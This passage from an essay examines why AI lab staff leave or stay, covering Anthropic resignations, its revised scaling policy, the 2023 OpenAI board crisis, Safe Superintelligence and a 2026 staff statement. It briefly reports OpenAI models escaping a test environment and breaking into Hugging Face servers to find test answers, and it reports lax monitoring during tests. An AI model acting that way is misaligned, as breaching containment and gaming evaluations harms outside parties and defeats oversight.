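In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He didn't name any decision he objected to. He mentioned two internal documents he had written, one of them about transparency and accountability, but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

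Sharma did not know what he would do next, but he hoped to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and do more coaching and group facilitation. In his letter, he writes warmly about his colleagues and says he had achieved what he wanted at the company. The letter reads partly as a protest and partly as an account of someone who wanted a different life, so it is not strong evidence that a more careful Anthropic would have kept him.

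Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he resigned in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

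Coxon left Anthropic after only four months. He told Mills that this was two months before his first shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to list on the stock market. That makes his stated motive more credible. He still held equity in OpenAI, but a public warning that AI could kill everyone was unlikely to raise its value.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China made it easier to justify pushing on. His complaint was therefore about the race itself, and Anthropic could have resolved it only by leaving the race or persuading others to slow down too. A flow ratio would count him as an engineer Anthropic had gained from OpenAI.

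Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the probability above 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Curi described the endorsements from several people as a remarkable show of solidarity.

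Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, so their jobs, rather than their level of fear, may explain why Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Hubinger's job was to make AI safer, and Carlsmith had named him as someone whose work at Anthropic seemed worthwhile. Coxon's job was to make the models more powerful, which anyone who shared his fears would have found harder to defend than Hubinger's work.

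Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh quit around the end of August 2026 and publicly explained why on 26 November, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). The explanation begins with Zarkesh's loss of confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

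Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's good intentions have made it less cautious. Employees who believe their company will handle AI better than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and they find it easier to excuse compromises that help it stay ahead. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually favoured pushing towards AI systems that improve themselves.

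The same belief gives employees a motive to think badly of OpenAI and China, because the case for racing weakens as rivals look more trustworthy. Zarkesh argues that this suspicion has held back cooperation between companies and between countries. Zarkesh adds that people whose identity rests on doing good find it especially painful to consider that their work may be harmful.

The letter reflects Zarkesh's views in November better than the reasons for resigning in August. In between, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and reports thinking quite differently as a result. Anthropic had also changed, and Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next big training run, bringing in outside evaluators and moving many capability researchers to safety. The delay came after the resignation, so we can't tell whether Zarkesh would have stayed if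 it had come earlier.

Neither Coxon nor Zarkesh is known to have taken a job at another frontier lab.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Zarkesh gives two examples of Anthropic giving up a safety policy because of competition. The company decided to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business customer does with Claude, but then reversed that decision. It also dropped a commitment to pause.

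That commitment was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models gained dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. If a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

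The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

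Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

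The new version also raised a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is reached when a model could double the pace of AI progress. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold.

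Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one of its executives as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The most cautious lab was now making much the same argument against slowing down alone that opponents of restraint had long made.

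Williams and Freund also describe a more practical reason for the change, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

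Critics replied that Anthropic was partly responsible for the false impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was satisfied with how Karnofsky himself had described such commitments, but recalled that Anthropic employees had not presented the company's commitments as depending on what other companies did. If people chose jobs partly because of such assurances, this is the mission drift that Besley and Ghatak warned about.

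Williams and Freund feared that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a pause would have warned the world in a way that another published report could not, and that a company which blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation. Even so, they were fairly favourable to the new policy, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took the change as an alarming sign. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

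Of the three people who resigned, only Zarkesh has publicly linked the decision to the change, citing it as one example among several. Sharma left 15 days before the new version took effect. He led a safety team, so he may have known about the change in advance, but his letter does not mention it. Coxon joined around May, after the pause commitment had been removed.

If that commitment had been keeping many safety-minded researchers at Anthropic, some of them should have left in the spring and said why, but the known departures include no such wave. Perhaps employees, like Williams and Freund, had never expected the company to pause, or perhaps they accepted the argument about competitors. The timing also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Version 3.0 took effect the same day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and Amodei rejected it two days later, so employees who were unhappy about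 the policy had a new reason that week to be proud of their company.

### Dylan Scandinaro's move to OpenAI

In early 2026 Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for preparing the company for the dangers of its more powerful models. SignalFire's figures suggest that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI are rare. Altman announced the appointment and said that Scandinaro had "his work cut out for him", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. A few weeks earlier, Andrea Vallone had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

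Scandinaro's reasons are not known. The job had attracted attention for its unusually high pay, and it offered more authority than most safety researchers ever have. He may also have thought he could make more of a difference at OpenAI. Carlsmith had accepted that safety-minded people should ask how useful one more of them would be at Anthropic, compared with another company, a nonprofit or a government. Someone who took that question seriously might well choose the less cautious lab, especially for a senior position.

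This complicates the idea that safety-minded researchers choose employers by how careful they are. A less careful lab can recruit them by offering responsibility for a serious problem, perhaps without slowing down. But it must convince them that they will have some power, and the Superalignment team's experience gave Scandinaro reason to be wary of that promise.

Other departures from Anthropic had nothing obvious to do with safety. VKTR's *A World in Peril* mentions that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur also left around the same time to "start something new".

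### Would more caution have kept them?

The resignations can be read as supporting the view that caution helps a lab keep staff. Zarkesh complained that Anthropic had loosened its policies and pushed the frontier forward, and Sharma complained that pressure made it hard to act on values. On this reading, both might have stayed at a more cautious company. Not everyone who left was a safety specialist. Coxon and Zarkesh helped make Anthropic's models more capable, and they left because they thought the company was moving too fast. A lab that refuses to slow down for fear of losing capability researchers may lose some of them anyway.

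But none of the three is known to have gone to a lab they considered more careful. Anthropic was already widely seen as the most careful lab, so they had nowhere better to go within the industry. Some of the people who left OpenAI had also turned to independent or nonprofit work. The people who care most about caution may end up outside the frontier labs altogether, which would limit what any lab could gain by holding back.

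The choice rule shows how both readings can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher who ignored caution would value a year at OpenAI at $1.2 million, a year at Anthropic at $1 million and a year at a nonprofit at $200,000. Suppose also that Anthropic has two more units of caution than OpenAI, and the nonprofit has six more than OpenAI. The researcher prefers OpenAI if they would give up less than $100,000 a year for each unit of caution, Anthropic if they would give up between $100,000 and $200,000, and the nonprofit if they would give up more than $200,000.

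If Anthropic adds one unit of caution at a cost of $50,000 to each employee, the range of people who prefer it widens to those who would give up between about $83,000 and $250,000 per unit. It gains people from OpenAI and keeps some who would otherwise have left the industry. If the same unit costs each employee $300,000, no one prefers Anthropic. Those who would give up less than about $167,000 per unit prefer OpenAI, and those who would give up more prefer the nonprofit. Whether restraint keeps the most worried staff therefore depends heavily on how much it costs them.

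The example leaves out people like Carlsmith and Hubinger, who are as frightened as those who quit but think a frontier lab is where they can do something about the danger. For them, a safer employer with no access to frontier models may be a worse place to work. A lab could keep more of these people by giving them safety work. Zarkesh praised Anthropic's transfer of capability researchers to safety, which might have suited Coxon if it had come before he resigned. But a company that intends to stay at the frontier can't move all its researchers to safety, because it still needs people to train the next model.

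The evidence comes from a handful of people at a company with thousands of employees. Zarkesh observes that few people leave Anthropic, and those who leave quietly, for money or a more interesting project, rarely publish letters. The public cases show that some safety-minded staff will leave even the lab with the most cautious reputation, but not how common this is.

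## When staff moved against restraint

Coxon and Zarkesh wanted Anthropic to slow down, but people who argue against restraint can point to employees who opposed it. In 2021, two Google researchers left after the company declined to release their chatbot. In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to quit when the board dismissed Sam Altman, who had led the company's move into commercial products. In 2025, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had ruled out early products, left for Meta.

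### Google's unreleased chatbot

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google called Meena, which the company later developed into LaMDA. They wanted Google to take the chatbot further, and Google reportedly rebuffed them, according to NBC Chicago. In 2021 they left and founded Character.AI, which let people create chatbots and talk to other users' chatbots.

Two years later, Shazeer said on a podcast that Google had hesitated for years because it was afraid of what would follow if a chatbot said something wrong (Business Insider's *A former Google researcher behind a seminal AI paper* (2023)). He was running a competing chatbot company by then, so he had an incentive to portray Google as timid, and Gulf News describes Google's reason for shelving Meena as unclear. But his explanation is plausible, because Google's main business is helping people find information, and a chatbot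 that made things up could have damaged it.

If Shazeer is right, Google was mostly protecting its reputation. A researcher who fears losing control of advanced AI has little reason to admire a company for avoiding embarrassing answers. Google's delay therefore repelled the two people who had built the chatbot, and probably won the company few admirers among safety-minded researchers elsewhere. If Google had justified the delay by citing severe risks, it might have repelled the same two people but attracted others.

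The delay probably cost Shazeer and De Freitas little in pay, but they lost the chance to see the public use what they had made. They could get that chance elsewhere because investors were willing to back them. Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023 with no revenue.

In 2024 both men returned to Google, in the deal for which it paid more than $2 billion. They brought 30 others with them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. That comes to more than $60 million a person, although part of the money paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology. The price strongly supports the pessimists' case, because Google was rehiring two researchers it had lost three years earlier after declining to release a product.

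By 2024, however, Google had released its own chatbot, so Shazeer was not returning to a company that was still holding back. Character.AI had originally needed to build its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. Now it could use models that others had trained, and it planned to focus on adapting them and on its product. That would have left less to do for a researcher who mainly wanted to design new models. Shazeer may have left Google to ship a product and left Character.AI to keep working at the frontier. If so, he might have found a halt to training even harder to accept than a halt to releases.

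Google could not keep him for long even after it had sped up, since he left again for OpenAI in 2026.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. In its announcement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal.

By Monday Altman had an offer from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The staff had written the board a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", the Sun Journal reported. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, they demanded that the whole board resign and Altman return, and warned that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. By the end of that day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board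 stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023) reported. Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted what he had done, was among them.

Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night, the fifth day of the crisis. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not use it if 97% of the staff would leave. If a board one day orders a frontier lab to slow down, the staff may again side with the chief executive, and a rich company may be ready to hire them all.

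The employees also had money at stake. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was in its final stages when the board acted (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. After he did, the sale was on again, and the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

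If $1 billion were split evenly among 770 people, each would get about $1.3 million. The average was probably lower, because other investors could sell too, but long-serving employees must have expected far more than recent recruits. Employees also stood to lose on the shares they kept, since few investors would pay much for a company whose staff had left.

Moving to Microsoft would not have saved the sale. For anyone who wanted to sell their shares, the best outcome was Altman's return to OpenAI, and the letter was a way to bring that about. Some signers may never have intended to work for Microsoft, and the board agreed to Altman's return before they had to decide.

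Even an employee who agreed with the board had reason to sign the letter. Suppose a researcher owned $2 million of OpenAI shares and thought the company would be more careful without Altman, and that she valued this extra care at $500,000 (the numbers are invented). If her colleagues stayed, she would keep her shares and get the more careful company. If most of them left, she would hold nearly worthless shares in a lab that could no longer train a frontier model, so its caution would do little good. If she expected them to leave, she would be better off helping to bring Altman back. Similarly, in a bank run, people who think the bank is sound still withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to.

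Employees also faced social pressure to sign. They signed by name, and by Monday night only 23 people had not signed. Colleagues could notice who was missing, and so could Altman if he returned. A secret ballot would have revealed more about what the staff thought.

It is also doubtful that the staff were voting on restraint. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not announce a delay to any model or product. Fortune (2023) did report that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how quickly to commercialise generative AI and how to reduce its potential harm. Wikipedia's article *Safe Superintelligence* attributes Sutskever's vote to concerns about communication and trust, and mentions separately that he and others believed OpenAI was neglecting safety for commercial opportunities. But an employee who read only the board's statement would not have known that speed had anything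 to do with the decision.

The staff therefore compared a leader they knew with directors who would not explain themselves. Some might have chosen differently with more information. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that events such as Leike's complaint about computing power and the revelation of exit contracts that had kept former staff quiet appeared to confirm the board's suspicions. If the directors had presented their evidence in November, or had fired Altman for refusing to delay a model they considered dangerous, the vote would have been a much better test of how staff respond to restraint.

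### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI the following May. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, an AI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. According to its website, SSI has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The founders promised to release nothing before it.

SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, according to its website, though it is often described as the cautious alternative to OpenAI. It holds back releases but not research. People who work there give up users, revenue and, so far, published papers, but they can still make models more powerful, and they never have to interrupt an experiment to prepare a launch.

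SSI evidently found people willing to work for years without a product. It had ten employees in September 2024, when it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, according to Calcalist. It raised another $2 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees and its valuation had grown roughly sixfold in less than a year. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is almost $140 million per employee, about eight times what Anthropic had raised per employee by 2022. SSI wanted a small team, so its size does not show how many researchers would have liked to join.

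SSI did lose one of its founders. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company, been turned down, and then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive, for its own superintelligence project. In a message to staff and investors that SSI (2025) published, Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company had been "winding down" and had ended on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever added that SSI had the computing power and the team it needed.

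Gross has not publicly blamed the lack of a product for his departure, and new labs without any policy of restraint have also lost founders. Thinking Machines was also founded by a former OpenAI executive and also raised billions, but it released its first product in October 2025. Four of its co-founders left within about a year. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, write that such companies have trouble keeping people because Meta and the established labs can pay more in cash, have more chips, and offer shares that are easier to sell or closer to a stock market listing. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told the reporters that the departures were mostly about money.

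The same person said that some employees had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product direction, though the company had since dealt with the problem. Kahn and Goldman also noticed that three of the people who returned to OpenAI would work under its head of products, perhaps because they wanted to build things that customers would use. SSI would not suit people like that, but it warned them before they joined, whereas Thinking Machines employees had to wait to find out what they were building.

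In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in SSI and gave it access to its newest systems. NVIDIA (2026) did not disclose the amount, which Globes put at about $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and that its research was now worth scaling up (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This should remove one reason researchers have to prefer an established lab.

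The announcement also leaves unclear how much SSI had been holding back. If its research only became worth scaling in 2026, it may have had nothing worth selling before then. A company asks much more of its staff when it keeps a finished, profitable model off the market than when it is still looking for a method.

Investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever towards a launch. In August one of them predicted that SSI would release its first model within days, but nothing appeared. By 14 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The promise is also less firm than it was, since Sutskever said in late 2025 that even a company heading straight for superintelligence might release its work gradually.

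Waiting has probably cost SSI's staff a good deal of money. Dina put the company's valuation at $32 billion in July 2026, about the same as in the spring of 2025, while Anthropic's had grown to nearly $1 trillion. Anyone who chose SSI over Anthropic in 2025 has so far missed that growth. It isn't known how many staff have left SSI, but apart from Gross, it has had no prominent departures like those at Thinking Machines.

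### What staff stood to lose

| Company | What it did | What staff stood to lose | Where they could go | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Did not release a chatbot | The chance to ship what they had built | A company of their own | The two researchers left |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dismissed its chief executive | Their leader and a share sale at an $86 billion valuation | Microsoft, which promised jobs for all | 97% threatened to leave, and the board gave way |
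| SSI, 2024–2026 | Released no product | Users, publications and faster-growing shares elsewhere | Meta and other labs with large offers | The chief executive left, but the staff grew from 10 to more than 50 |

SSI's employees arguably gave up the most, since they had no product, no papers and no early share sale on the scale of OpenAI's. Yet as far as outsiders know, SSI is the only one of the three companies where staff did not rebel or leave over a decision to hold back. The most likely explanation is that they had agreed to it, since anyone unwilling to work without a product would have turned down the job. People seem to react much more strongly when they lose something they were already counting on. Shazeer and De Freitas had already built their chatbot when Google refused to release it, and OpenAI's staff had joined a company led by Altman and were weeks away from selling their shares.

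This is a problem for a successful lab that wants to slow down, because it can't choose its staff again. Most of them joined while it was training and selling new models, and many own shares whose price reflects the expectation that it will continue. SSI shows that a lab can recruit people on strict terms from the beginning, but imposing those terms on thousands of people who joined without them is a different task.

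The other condition was an attractive alternative. Shazeer could raise money, and OpenAI's staff had an offer from a company with enough computing power to continue their work. Without Microsoft's promise, the letter would have been much less frightening, because few employers could have taken on 700 people at once. An engineer less famous than Shazeer may be just as annoyed by a delay but have no better job to go to.

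At OpenAI, loyalty to Altman and money were both reasons to sign, and it is impossible to separate them. But the share sale can't have been the only reason, because 97% of the company signed, and the signers must have included recent recruits with few or no shares to sell. They may have admired Altman, distrusted the board or not wanted their team to break up.

Some safety-minded staff also signed the employee letter. Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, signed within three days of voting to dismiss Altman. Kokotajlo later estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and only 23 employees across the company had not signed by Monday night. If his estimate holds for that November, at least a few safety researchers signed even if all 23 holdouts worked on safety, and probably most of the safety researchers did.

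By August 2024 nearly half of the safety group had left, and very likely some of those who left over safety had signed the letter. Kokotajlo resigned that April, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. These departures are a better guide than the letter to how much the people who left cared about caution, because each of them decided alone and had months to think. When they were asked to sign in November 2023, they had a weekend, very little information and hundreds of colleagues who were signing too.

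Those departures do not show that safety-minded researchers wanted the strictest employer they could find. Of the people in the OpenAI departures table, only Sutskever went to SSI. Schulman, who wanted to do more alignment research, joined Anthropic two months after SSI's launch, although Anthropic was selling a chatbot and SSI had promised not to sell anything until it was safe. SSI was tiny then and may not have offered him a job. But Anthropic already had frontier models and an established team studying them, which may have mattered more to an alignment researcher than SSI's promise.

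## The 2026 staff campaign for slower development

Most employees who worry about AI risk have not resigned from their labs. In 2026 many of them pressed for change from inside, which Hirschman called voice, as opposed to exit. They signed a joint statement, donated to politicians whom one of their own executives was spending millions to defeat, and argued with managers about company policy. Hirschman saw that managers have more reason to listen to employees who could easily leave, but that those employees have less reason to argue.

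### The Pacing the Frontier statement

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

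The signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their individual comments, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, are more varied. One OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A third had once wished that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

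The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

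Several people from earlier sections signed, among them Leike, Schulman, Carlsmith, Hubinger, Achiam and Coxon, who resigned in September. So did Joel Pobar, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025. Counting job moves would put Pobar among those who preferred a less cautious lab, but his signature suggests that he still cared about the pace of AI. At least five OpenAI employees who listed pretraining as their area of work also signed, although capability researchers like them are the people a lab is supposed to lose if it slows down.

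### Who signed at each company

Andrew Trask calculated signing rates on the evening of 28 July. Mowshowitz reports that Trask searched the list for each employer's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

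Anthropic had about a fifth of the staff in the table and half of the signatures. Its employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. We would expect a gap like this if people who worry about AI risk tend to choose the more cautious lab.

The other half came from 549 people who worked at OpenAI or Google. If worry about the pace of AI were enough to make people change employers, many of them would presumably have moved to Anthropic already. Some may have tried and failed to get a job there. Others may like their work, earn more where they are or think they can do more good at a less cautious company.

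The rates are rough. LinkedIn listed more people at Anthropic in July than the 5,300 or so who reportedly worked there in November. Google's rate is probably too high for DeepMind, because the signatures come from across Google, including its cloud business, while the headcount used to calculate the rate, 10,219, can only be the staff of its AI lab. The counts also cover all kinds of employees, including a recruiter and an account executive who signed at Anthropic, so the table doesn't show how many researchers at each company were worried.

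Signing was also easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. OpenAI's staff could see that two of their most senior research leaders had signed, but the first employees to sign may not have known that the company would endorse the statement. Some of Anthropic's signers may also have started to worry only after they joined, because colleagues persuaded them or because they saw what the models could do. In that case the gap would partly reflect how working at Anthropic changes people's views, rather than who chooses to work there.

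The signatures are weak evidence of what staff would do if a single lab slowed down. The signers asked a government to act, gave up no pay or equity, and could stay anonymous. They also endorsed the claim that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described as a growing consensus among the people building AI. Someone who holds that view might support an international agreement and still think it foolish for their own employer to stop first. If every lab had to slow down under the same rules, researchers could not avoid the slowdown by changing jobs, and labs would largely stop fearing that they would lose researchers to a faster rival.

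The signature counts suggest that limits on the pace of AI development and limits on how AI is used appeal to different people. OpenAI staff gave 350 signatures, almost four times as many as they had given the Pentagon letter by the end of February. Google staff gave 199, about a third of their earlier number.

### Political donations

Donating is a more expensive way for staff to voice their views. Pho and Waldron (2026) analysed federal election filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to see what OpenAI and Anthropic staff gave to candidates and political committees with a position on AI regulation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local published their analysis as *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*.

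OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $50 million to two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. One network supported Donald Trump. The other, Leading the Future, backs candidates friendly to the AI industry and spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had championed a state AI safety law and was running for Congress.

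Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores's campaign a total of $86,000, two together gave $205,000 to a committee that supported him, and one gave $200,000 to another pro-Bores committee. Seventeen gave a total of $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco whose earlier AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. These donations add up to $584,000, most of it from one research engineer.

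At Anthropic, the staff and the chief executive were on the same side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and five employees, including Leike, gave it another $2.2 million. The company had announced a $20 million gift to a group campaigning for more regulation, according to Hadas Gold of CNN. A sixth employee gave $790,000 to a committee supporting Bores. Separately, 45 employees together gave his campaign $254,000, and 34 gave Wiener $200,000.

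A few rich donors dominate these totals, so the number of donors is a better guide to opinion. Based on Trask's staff numbers, about 0.8% of Anthropic's employees and 0.15% of OpenAI's gave to Bores, a ratio of about five to one. For Wiener the ratio was about four to one. Both ratios are a little higher than the three-to-one ratio of signatures, even though giving money costs more than signing and Amodei's example may matter less when employees spend their own savings. The difference between the two workforces therefore seems real, but the donors are few, and people also choose candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

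Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees have a good deal of power because they are hard to replace. She assumed they also had job security.

### What OpenAI's staff changed

Curi reported that in the autumn Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. That is more than 40 times what OpenAI's staff gave in the donations above, so if the criticism persuaded him, it did far more to counter his political spending than their donations did. The money was his own, however, and Gold reported that OpenAI had told staff in a memo that it would not fund political groups.

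OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. Employees told Curi that they had helped move it from resisting new rules to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. The researchers' influence is more believable because this source had no obvious reason to flatter them.

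An OpenAI spokesperson said the company valued internal debate but based its policy on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. Other sources told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and to the safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. All of these pressures grew at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change the staff caused.

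An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. Pay for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and the investor reasoned that a company that angers them may lose them to a rival. This is one investor's opinion, and Curi does not report any researcher threatening to leave. But a manager who believes it will make concessions before anyone resigns, so concern about safety could change how OpenAI behaves without appearing in the data on job moves.

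Some of the changes brought OpenAI's practices closer to Anthropic's. On 12 September, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access to the company, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This resembles the copying that Amodei calls a race to the top, although the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI an urgent reason to let outsiders check its work.

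Employees who raised concerns inside OpenAI had less success. Months before the break-in, two of them warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats described this exchange, citing The New York Times. If the account is right, staff raised the problem that later embarrassed the company but could not get it fixed.

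OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the team's work on biology and cybersecurity into the groups that build them. The case for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that warnings sent to a central team can be easy to file and ignore. But repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff. People also kept leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, Axios reported.

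Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, publicly resigned in July over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local. He also donated to Wiener's campaign, either before or after resigning, which shows that one person can both leave a company (exit) and press for change (voice).

### The dismissals of October 2026

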